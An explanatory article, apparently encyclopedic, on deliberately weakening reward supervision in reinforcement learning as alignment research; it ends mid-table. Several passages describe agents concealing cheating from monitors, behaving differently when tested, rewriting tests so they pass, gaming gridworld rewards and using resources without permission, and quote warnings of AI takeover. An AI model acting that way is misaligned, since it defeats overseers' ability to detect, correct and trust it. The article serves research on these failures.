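# Reinforcement Learning with Weakened or Altered Supervision as Alignment Research

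## What supervision means in reinforcement learning, and how it can be weakened

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and adjusts to score higher next time. Whatever produces the reward (a game's scoreboard, a person, a test suite) supervises the agent. Most research takes the reward as given and looks for better ways to maximise it. A smaller line of work belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers in this area deliberately weaken or alter the supervision by hiding the reward on most attempts, corrupting it, or replacing it with a reward for something else. They then measure what the agent learned using a better reward that they withheld during training.

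### Policy, episode and reward

The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what has happened so far. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes the thermostat settles on a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

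A thermostat trained by reinforcement learning is never told what to do at 65 degrees. It learns about the task only from the reward, so a fault in the reward becomes a fault in the behaviour. If the target is 70 degrees and the thermometer used to compute the reward reads three degrees high, the same training will reliably produce a room at 67.

A language model fits the same scheme with some simplifications. The prompt is the starting state, the whole response counts as a single action, and one prompt with its response makes an episode. The reward usually scores the response as a whole. Lambert also stresses that a classical agent begins with a random policy, while a language model begins with everything it learned in pretraining. This complicates any experiment with poor rewards, because a language model that ends up competent may have had the ability already, whereas a competent thermostat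 must have learned from its reward.

### Rewards from people and rewards from checks

Most tasks that people care about do not come with a score, as games do, so the objective is available only through the intentions of the person who wants the task done (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives a reward from those intentions. In an early large demonstration, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), asked people to choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the real reward function, with human feedback on less than 1% of what they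 did. Leike, Krueger and colleagues list other forms of feedback that researchers have tried, including demonstrations, numerical scores and judgements on single actions.

A reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, who worked on it, gives two examples. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, writes out its working, and puts the final answer in a box. A short program extracts the boxed answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it against a few known values. The team had first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards.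 "Verifiable" is a broader term because it also covers programs that a test suite can check even where no single correct answer exists.

The maths verifier is only as useful as its label, here the number 77. Somebody had to work out or look up that number, and labels for harder questions in medicine or finance are expensive.

### From a group of answers to a learning signal

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If a model already answers a question correctly nine times in ten, one more correct answer is hardly news. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. Older methods trained an extra network to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with something simpler, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times (64 times in the original experiments),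 and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the two rewarded answers more likely and the other two less likely. The table shows this group and others.

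| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The standard deviations here are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of answers. Some software divides by three instead, which changes the ±1 in the first row to about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, the group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. Anyone comparing two training runs should check that both use the same divisor.

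When all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group, whether all four answers are right or all four are wrong. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The all-wrong case is the bigger problem because it happens on the questions the model most needs to learn. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the exploration inefficiency problem.

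The only rewarded answer in a group, however, gets a large advantage, which is +1.73 in a group of four and would be +7.9 in a group of 64. Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the weight of questions on which nearly all answers get the same reward. Lambert notes that dropping it also shrinks the advantage of a single correct answer to a hard question, which may be the most valuable lesson in the batch.

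In the basic version of GRPO, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so a correct final number reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any wrong step that did not change the result. Most versions also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point and limits how far any reward, good or bad, can change the model.

### True reward and training reward

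Experiments with weakened supervision need to distinguish two rewards. The true reward is the score the designer cares about, computed by a procedure the experimenter trusts. The training reward is the score used to calculate advantages. In an ordinary RLVR run, people treat the two as identical, though they are not quite the same.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, gives a simple example of a false negative: a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the label is "1/2", although the two are equal. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that are rejected.

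The table above shows the effect of a single verifier error. If the model gives four wrong answers and the verifier mistakenly accepts one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, so training moves the model towards it. With the correct rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, the model would have learned nothing. If the model gives four right answers and the verifier mistakenly rejects one, training pushes the model away from that answer equally strongly.

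How common this is depends on the verifier. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to the MATH-500 competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Lambert writes that most RLVR setups can do without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation (scoring ever higher on a reward while doing worse at the real task) in these domains. The rule-based checker's results fit that view reasonably well, but the language model's do not. Code verifiers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In another study in the survey, an automated attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the software tasks sampled.

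The designer chooses what counts as the true reward. Gupta and Joshi usually define it as the correctness of the final answer. If the designer wants valid reasoning instead, a correct answer reached through a mistaken step becomes a false positive, and the same verifier has a higher measured error rate. Every result about weak supervision depends on this choice, so the experimenter has to state it.

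### What an experimenter can change

One option is to change **how often** the agent sees its reward. For example, a learner driver may practise every day with an instructor present on only one trip in ten, though the driving test will cover all of the learner's habits. In RLVR, the natural way to do this is to withhold labels. Each label is used to score every answer to its question, so withholding it hides the rewards for the whole group of answers.

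A missing reward is different from a reward of 0. If a program replaces the missing rewards in a group with zeros, every right answer whose reward was missing becomes a false negative, and the experiment now tests inaccurate rewards instead of rare ones. A missing reward is also different from what the literature calls a sparse reward, such as one given to a chess program only at the end of a game, because the chess program still receives a reward for every game it plays.

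The experimenter can also change **how accurate** the reward is. Suppose a pupil practises arithmetic with an answer key that contains misprints. The errors are random if the chance that the key misjudges an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. They are systematic if they follow some other property of the question or the answer, as when the key is wrong about every fraction. In controlled arithmetic tasks, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that systematic false negatives affected training much as random noise did, while systematic false positives could stall the model's performance below its normal level or destroy it. The worst errors are systematic false positives that an agent can learn to trigger, which are called exploitable errors.

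Finally, the reward can change in **what it is about or who gives it**. A restaurant owner might trust a food critic to judge the cook but be unable to pay for one every evening, and so measure how much food diners leave on their plates instead. This changes both what is judged and who judges it. The new measure may track the critic's opinion fairly well until the cook starts serving smaller portions, which reduce leftovers without improving the food. For a language model, the substitute might be a weaker model acting as judge, or the model's own majority vote. If a model answers a question four times and gets 7, 7, 7 and 9, majority voting takes 7 as the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer, and gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the correct answer is 9, the only correct response receives the normalized advantage of −1.73.

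These changes overlap. Replacing a strong judge with a weak one changes the source of the reward, but it nearly always changes the reward's accuracy too, and either change might cause a drop in performance. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a comparison run in which the strong judge makes errors at the same rate as the weak one.

### The 2016 definition

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 work on human comparisons, described the rare-reward version in a May 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, brought the idea to a much wider audience. Its section on "Scalable Oversight", the problem of supervising an agent when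 the true objective takes too many resources to evaluate often, credits the essay in a footnote as a source it draws on heavily.

In their definition, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of the timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. An agent that did well only on the episodes where it could see its reward would fail, so the agent has to make some use of the unlabelled episodes. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a random setting, where chance determines which rewards the agent sees, from an active one, where the agent asks for the rewards it expects to learn most from.

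The definition covers only how often the agent sees the reward, and the rewards it does see are accurate. But the same section of the paper briefly discusses the other changes. It considers easily checked substitutes for a person's considered judgement, such as whether an office cleaned by a robot has any visible dirt on the floor. Under distant supervision, it suggests giving a system noisy hints about the correct evaluation, or aggregate facts about its decisions.

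The idea has since returned in RLVR, with labelled questions in place of labelled episodes. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the true reward on questions with a known answer and a majority-vote reward on the rest, in one experiment with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions. Unlike in the 2016 setting, the unlabelled questions carry a training reward, which the model produces itself and which can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought the active setting was the most interesting, but semi-supervised methods for RLVR typically take the labelled set as given, according to *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). That paper studies which labels to acquire.

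## Why researchers weaken supervision on purpose

In 2016, Christiano proposed hiding most rewards from an agent during training for reasons related to control, even though agents that see fewer rewards usually learn more slowly. People will want to train agents on work that takes substantial resources to judge well, and an agent that rarely sees its reward is a small, testable version of that situation. He gave several arguments of unequal strength, and much of his case reappears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

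### Careful evaluation becomes affordable

Suppose a company can pay for 100 hours of expert judgement while it trains an agent over 10,000 episodes. The expert has 36 seconds per episode if every episode needs a reward, but a full hour for each rewarded episode if the agent can learn from rewards on only 1% of them. Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot for which the careful judgement is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, and a quick one is whether the user seems happy on walking in.

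A careful evaluation is also easier to design, because an expert with an hour can look for shortcuts that the designer of a 36-second check would have to anticipate. But even a careful evaluator has to score a record of the agent's behaviour in a way that makes behaving well the agent's best strategy. Christiano called this the reward engineering problem. He assumed that the evaluator is smarter than the agent and has plenty of time, and left it to semi-supervised reinforcement learning to make such evaluations practical.

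The problem is hard even then. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent that should draw an original picture copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent had to look at only one picture, but the evaluator would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture. An hour is hardly better than 36 seconds here, because the agent knows how it made the picture and the evaluator does not. Christiano suggested letting the evaluator see how the agent produced the picture, or training the agent to explain it. But he noted that an honest explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score.

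For some tasks, no amount of money can buy a trustworthy evaluation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) writes that people usually check a difficult judgement by trying the thing out or by hiring a better expert. He expects both methods to stop working, because eventually there will be no better expert to hire, and nobody wants to carry out an agent's plan to find out whether it injures someone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that overseeing systems less capable than people should be fairly easy, but that overseeing smarter ones is difficult because people have no way to obtain the ground truth.

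Leike hopes that judging work is easier than producing it, especially with an AI assistant. His team at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs that people had planted in code, and it missed fewer of them than a model without that training. The team then asked people to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. Those with the model's help did slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

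This argument applies to tasks where good judgement is available but expensive, such as a medical question that a specialist could settle in an afternoon. Needing fewer labels does not help if the specialist would still be wrong after a month.

### Cheap signals become evidence

If a user watches a robot and rewards it by pressing a button when it does well, the robot gets the most reward by getting the button pressed. It could achieve that by working well, but also by misleading the user or pressing the button itself.

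If the reward instead comes from a careful evaluation of one episode in a hundred, a button press earns the robot no reward, but it helps the robot estimate how well it did in the other ninety-nine. For example, 90% of the episodes with a press might pass the careful evaluation, compared with 20% of those without. If the robot starts pressing the button after every episode, a press no longer distinguishes good episodes from bad ones. The robot gains no reward and loses its best source of feedback on the episodes that aren't evaluated.

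Amodei and colleagues apply this reasoning to a robot that hides a mess under the rug. If the robot hid the mess, the user's reaction would no longer indicate the true reward, so the robot would avoid doing so. They suggest that such an agent may even have an incentive to be transparent, since it benefits from any easily obtained feedback about how a careful evaluation would turn out.

The more common remedy is to penalise cheating when someone catches it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out the incentives with a simple model. Cheating earns a reward *v* and costs *k*, concealing it costs a further *c*, and a detected cheat loses the reward with probability *p*. The payoffs are:

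open cheating = *v* × (1 − *p* × chance of detecting open cheating) − *k*

concealed cheating = *v* × (1 − *p* × chance of detecting concealed cheating) − *c* − *k*

The table uses invented numbers for the model: a reward of 1, costs of *k* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, and detection rates of 90% for open cheating and 20% for concealed cheating.

| Policy | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|
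| No penalty (*p* = 0) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Detected cheats lose the reward (*p* = 1) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Cheating earns nothing (*v* = 0) | −0.05 | −0.15 |

An agent that cheats does so openly when there is no penalty, but the penalty makes concealment the better option. The last row is the only one where both kinds of cheating earn less than giving up, which earns 0. The rug argument belongs in that row because it depends on the careful evaluator always looking under the rug. If the evaluator sometimes forgets, hiding a mess earns some reward again, as in the middle row.

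In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) concludes nearly the opposite of what was hoped in 2016. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on balance, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the designers intended. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive, and further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. An agent has reason to treat easily obtained signals as evidence only if it cannot fool whatever finally determines its reward.

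A capable agent might well fool its supervision. Amodei and colleagues point out that a physical device or a person has to produce every reward, so an agent could tamper with the device, or coerce or harm the person. Making evaluations rare does not prevent this and may make it worse, because each evaluation then carries more weight in training.

The evaluation can also deteriorate without any tampering. In another experiment that Leike describes, his team used reinforcement learning to train a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correctness. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

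The agent may also recognise when a careful evaluation is coming. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano from a lecture that November: "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." A cleaning robot that recognises inspection days can clean properly on those days and sweep dirt under the rug on the others. This counts as failure under the 2016 definition, but the experimenter will notice it only by computing the true reward on the episodes where the agent saw no reward.

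### What rewards alone cannot reveal

Some faults in a reward can't be detected from the rewards themselves. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied this problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. The paper measures failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for that world would have collected.

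"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for an agent that cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. In that case, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r* instead. A different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical, so the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original world, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror world.

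Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The agent's regret there is *M* − *G*. The highest possible total in the mirror world is *t* − *m*, so the agent's regret there is (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*. The two regrets sum to *M* − *m*, which is the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between *M* and *m* gives the theorem.

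The shower's high reward may therefore come from a broken sensor. It is equally possible that showering is excellent and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. The robot cannot determine which is true from anything it observes.

The assumption is extreme, because it removes any link between observed and true rewards. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem easier by limiting how many states could be corrupt, ensuring that the agent could never get trapped and could stay in any state, and giving many states a high true reward. They then considered one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that uses it only as evidence about the true reward, which is the behaviour hoped for in the rug argument.

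Both can still do almost as badly as possible. With *n* states that might be corrupt, there are cases in which each agent loses 1 − 1/*n* of a possible 1 per step in the long run, or 0.9 when *n* is ten. The agent that weighs evidence fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. It settles on whichever observed reward looks like the best sign of a high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state. (The result for this agent excludes some unusually even-handed starting beliefs.)

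The solution is to give the agent another source of information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the robot has nothing to check the shower reading against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

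They illustrate the difference with two states, a kitchen and a shower, at most one of which is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the same report that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower is worth 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in. It also observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, but the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

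More generally, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. It can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, since at most *q* of those readings are wrong and the majority is right. If this holds for every state, the average regret of the evidence-weighing agent falls to zero in the long run.

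Everitt and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet this condition in a version where the agent occasionally returns to the lab, where its sensors are reliable, and receives a careful human evaluation of some situation. Merely hiding the ordinary reward on 99 episodes in 100 does not meet it, because the agent still learns about each state only from within that state, and now has fewer readings. Similarly, withholding most of a maths verifier's labels from the model makes rewards rare without protecting the model from the verifier's blind spots.

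The positive result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a supervisor who makes the same misjudgement wherever the agent asks, and Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need a different analysis. If nothing limits the corruption, the impossibility result applies again, because an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source is wrong in the same way. For the same reason, adding two more graders to an experiment helps little if all three make the same mistakes.

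They also found a partial remedy that needs no extra information. The agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards, which makes it less likely to end up in a corrupt one. In the easier setting described above, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, this limits the long-run loss to about 0.06 per step.

### Neglected skills become measurable

An agent that rarely sees its reward has to notice for itself when something has changed, whereas a reward after every episode would soon reveal the change. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned in offices that a floor without visible dirt usually earns a good evaluation. It then starts work in a hospital, where a floor can look spotless and still be unsafe. A good agent would ask for a careful evaluation early on, while a poor one would keep judging floors by how they look. Given the same number of labels, the good agent should earn a higher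 true reward at the hospital.

Researchers can measure how an agent acts under uncertainty in a similar way. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything is a useful check, but the robot cannot keep asking. An experimenter can penalize the agent for each question and see whether it asks about the objects that matter.

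*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) suggests that coding agents might cheat much less if they asked which requirement has priority when two conflict. In its experiments, agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Two of the seven models followed the specification without further guidance. The other five cheated to satisfy the test in 88% of episodes. When the instructions included one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The experimenters supplied that sentence, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would have thought to ask.

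An agent may earn a higher true reward per label because it asked better questions or because it already knew more about floors. To isolate one skill, an experimenter needs a task on which only that skill helps.

### The work can start now

Christiano makes a general case for doing alignment research on existing techniques in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*. He argues that researchers understand these techniques better than they understand future ones and can run experiments on them. The results will also be especially relevant if the problem becomes urgent sooner than expected. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning suits this approach because researchers can study it using any task with a score. Amodei and colleagues propose Atari games in which the agent rarely receives the real score and must rely on the one displayed on the screen, which it might be able to alter.

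The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since asked for experiments of roughly this kind. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of AISI's research agenda, notes that methods for overseeing AI often need very large models before any effect appears, and that even with frontier models, researchers have had trouble showing benefits from anything beyond a minimal two-turn exchange. AISI therefore wants settings where a weak signal supervises a capable but small model, so that research can move faster. Hiding rewards is one way to build such a setting, because the experimenter creates the gap between supervisor and task instead of waiting for a model more capable than its supervisors. The drawback is that a small model may be unable to find the deceptions that matter most, so if it doesn't deceive, the reason may be that it never discovered how.

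Christiano now considers the underlying problem urgent. In Toronto in November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." In Field's summary (*'Sock puppets'*, 2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued there that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score without teaching it to genuinely help people. In September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, Christiano had written that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as they can. Theorists had long thought that this might lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence, and he said recent incidents had shown that the danger was more than theoretical.

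*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives a small controlled example of the gap between scores and real help, which a more accurate measure of output only partly closed. On a repair task that rewarded reported results, training brought the reported score close to its maximum while actual repair work declined. Training on a task that rewarded verified output increased real work, but some of the increase came from resources the model had no permission to use.

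The same research could also speed up AI development, because a method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the labels saves money for anyone training a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano himself on the labs' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants this pause to last until the labs can secure their models and research secrets. Taken literally, the pause would cover a new training algorithm whose main benefit is needing fewer labels.

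The best reply is that developers who cannot afford careful evaluation will probably train on cheap signals anyway. That justifies some work on label efficiency, but it is a weak defence of a study that reports only how many labels it saved. An experiment that fixes the number of labels and measures whether the agent deceives its cheap supervisor is easier to defend, because it is less useful for building stronger models and provides more evidence about when a reward is safe to use. In Patel's account, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

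## Setting up the experiment: a hidden true reward, comparison runs and a score

Researchers who weaken an agent's supervision still have to judge everything the agent does to measure how much the weaker supervision harms its performance. They usually choose a task that is easy to judge and hide the judgements from the agent.

### Choosing a task

According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), in a suitable task the training reward can differ from the true reward, but researchers can still calculate the true reward exactly and with little compute. In ordinary maths problems the two rewards rarely differ, since matching the answer key is nearly the same as being right. Researchers have tried four kinds of task that meet both conditions, but each is somewhat unrealistic.

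The smallest are grid worlds, in which an agent moves around a board one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of them, none larger than ten squares by ten, each with a visible reward and a hidden performance function. In the boat race world, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, while the hidden function measures its progress around the track. The agent can get as much visible reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow square as by going around the track. In the absent supervisor world, the visible reward includes a 30-point penalty for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden function applies the penalty every time. Within a million steps of training, two standard agents learned to step back and forth in the first world and to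 take the shortcut in the second when the supervisor was absent.

The true reward in a grid world is easy to obtain and contains no errors, because the designers wrote it. But Leike and colleagues acknowledge that such simple worlds leave out every problem that arises from complexity, and that each performance function is tailored to its own world. The test can also seem unfair, since the agent in the boat race gets no indication that laps matter.

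In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the worlds to text and left the goals out of the prompts, partly because a model that had read about these worlds might imitate safe behaviour. In the absent supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the visible reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell.

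Their results also show how a hidden score can mislead. In the boat race, one Qwen model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of roughly 45, once the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. Some of the apparent cheating was therefore due to missing instructions, although another Qwen model scored 48.42 without that instruction. The second model also did very well in an environment that tests whether an agent lets itself be shut down, but because it misidentified the shutdown square as an item to collect. The only way to catch this kind of false success is to read a sample of episodes.

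In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a series of increasingly complex experiments, starting with balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, and the experiment tests whether it still learns nearly as quickly as it would with a reward on all of them. They thought success was quite likely because the reward is so simple. The next step is Atari games with the score withheld. An agent might have to pause the game to see its score, or it might ask how many points it earned on a few chosen frames, such as those in which an enemy ship blows up. The last step is a task with a more complicated reward, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion. If the agent needed few enough rewards, people could supply them directly.

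A game's score is still much simpler than a careful human judgement. It also covers only what the game's designer decided to count, so an experimenter who wants to measure cheating has to add a way to detect it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting loopholes in text games, so that a program can check whether an agent used one. This makes cheating easy to measure, but only when the agent uses a planted loophole.

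Generated arithmetic gives the experimenter the most control. Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors of their own design to a correct verifier. They tuned the difficulty so that models answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start and 90% after training with correct rewards. This large gap makes any harm from a bad reward easy to see. A generator can also produce new questions indefinitely, so a model cannot score well by memorising old ones.

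*Countdown-Code* creates a loophole by putting an arithmetic puzzle in two files that the model can edit. The model can solve the puzzle, replace the numbers with easier ones, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Only solving the original puzzle earns the true reward. The faults in both designs are simpler than those of real verifiers, which may have several interacting failure modes, as Egashira and colleagues point out.

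### Treating a large reward model as the truth

These tasks are unlike the open-ended requests that people make of a chatbot, where the true reward is human preference and collecting enough human labels to plot a curve is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxy models and scored the results with the gold model.

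They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training. The language model instead generates *n* answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves. They measured how far the optimised model had drifted from its starting point with the KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, and wrote *d* for its square root. With the starting model's gold score set to 0:

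best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's faults offset it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2 and falls to 0.75 by *d* = 3. For best-of-*n*, the drift depends only on *n* (KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*), so the peak comes at about 150 answers and the lower score at about 22,000. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to 60,000.

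In their experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so an experiment with less data would test a nearly useless reward rather than a weak one. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL, than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the team suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

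They could not find an equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the peak gold score grows in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, which is very slow. They went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and if the rule continues to hold, raising the peak score by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion.

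The rule held up fairly well when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. They increased *M* by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their result concerns more varied data, not more judgements of the same prompts. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy.

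Using a gold model makes the task realistic, but the gold model imitates human preferences imperfectly, and the design cannot measure that imperfection. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy would share some of the gold model's mistakes and look more reliable than it would if people were the judges. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and a stronger model might not follow the same curves at all.

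### Weakening one thing at several strengths

After choosing a task, the experimenter picks one property of the supervision to weaken. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this step. In one set of runs, they cut the number of training questions from 2,048 to 512, 64, 32 and 8 while keeping the rewards correct. When they had only 8 questions, they repeated each one eight times to keep the batch size at 64, so that it would not change along with the number of questions. In a second set, they corrupted the labels of up to 90% of the questions. In a third, they replaced the correct reward with substitutes derived from the model's own answers.

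Testing several levels of corruption is worth the extra runs because the damage may not be proportional to the level. For a Llama model on maths and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, performance on new questions fell once half or more of the labels were wrong. A study that tested only one level could easily have missed that threshold.

The choice of model can matter as much as the strength. A small Qwen model specialised in maths gained 29.7 points on the MATH-500 test after training on 8 maths questions until the training reward stopped rising. A Llama model trained the same way gained 10.8. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family, so a model from a second family is probably the most useful addition to a new study.

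Rahman and colleagues also filtered their questions for difficulty. They had each model answer every candidate question 16 times and kept the questions it got right between 1 and 15 times. This removes questions on which all the answers would probably earn the same reward and teach the model nothing. Filtering this way requires the correct answer to every candidate question. That is harmless in a study of how training behaves, but anyone claiming that a method needs only 8 labels would have to count the labels used for filtering too.

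### The comparison runs

Suppose the weakly supervised model gets 64% of new questions right. Whether that is a good score depends on how the same model does under other conditions. The scores below are invented.

| Run | True reward on new questions |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% |
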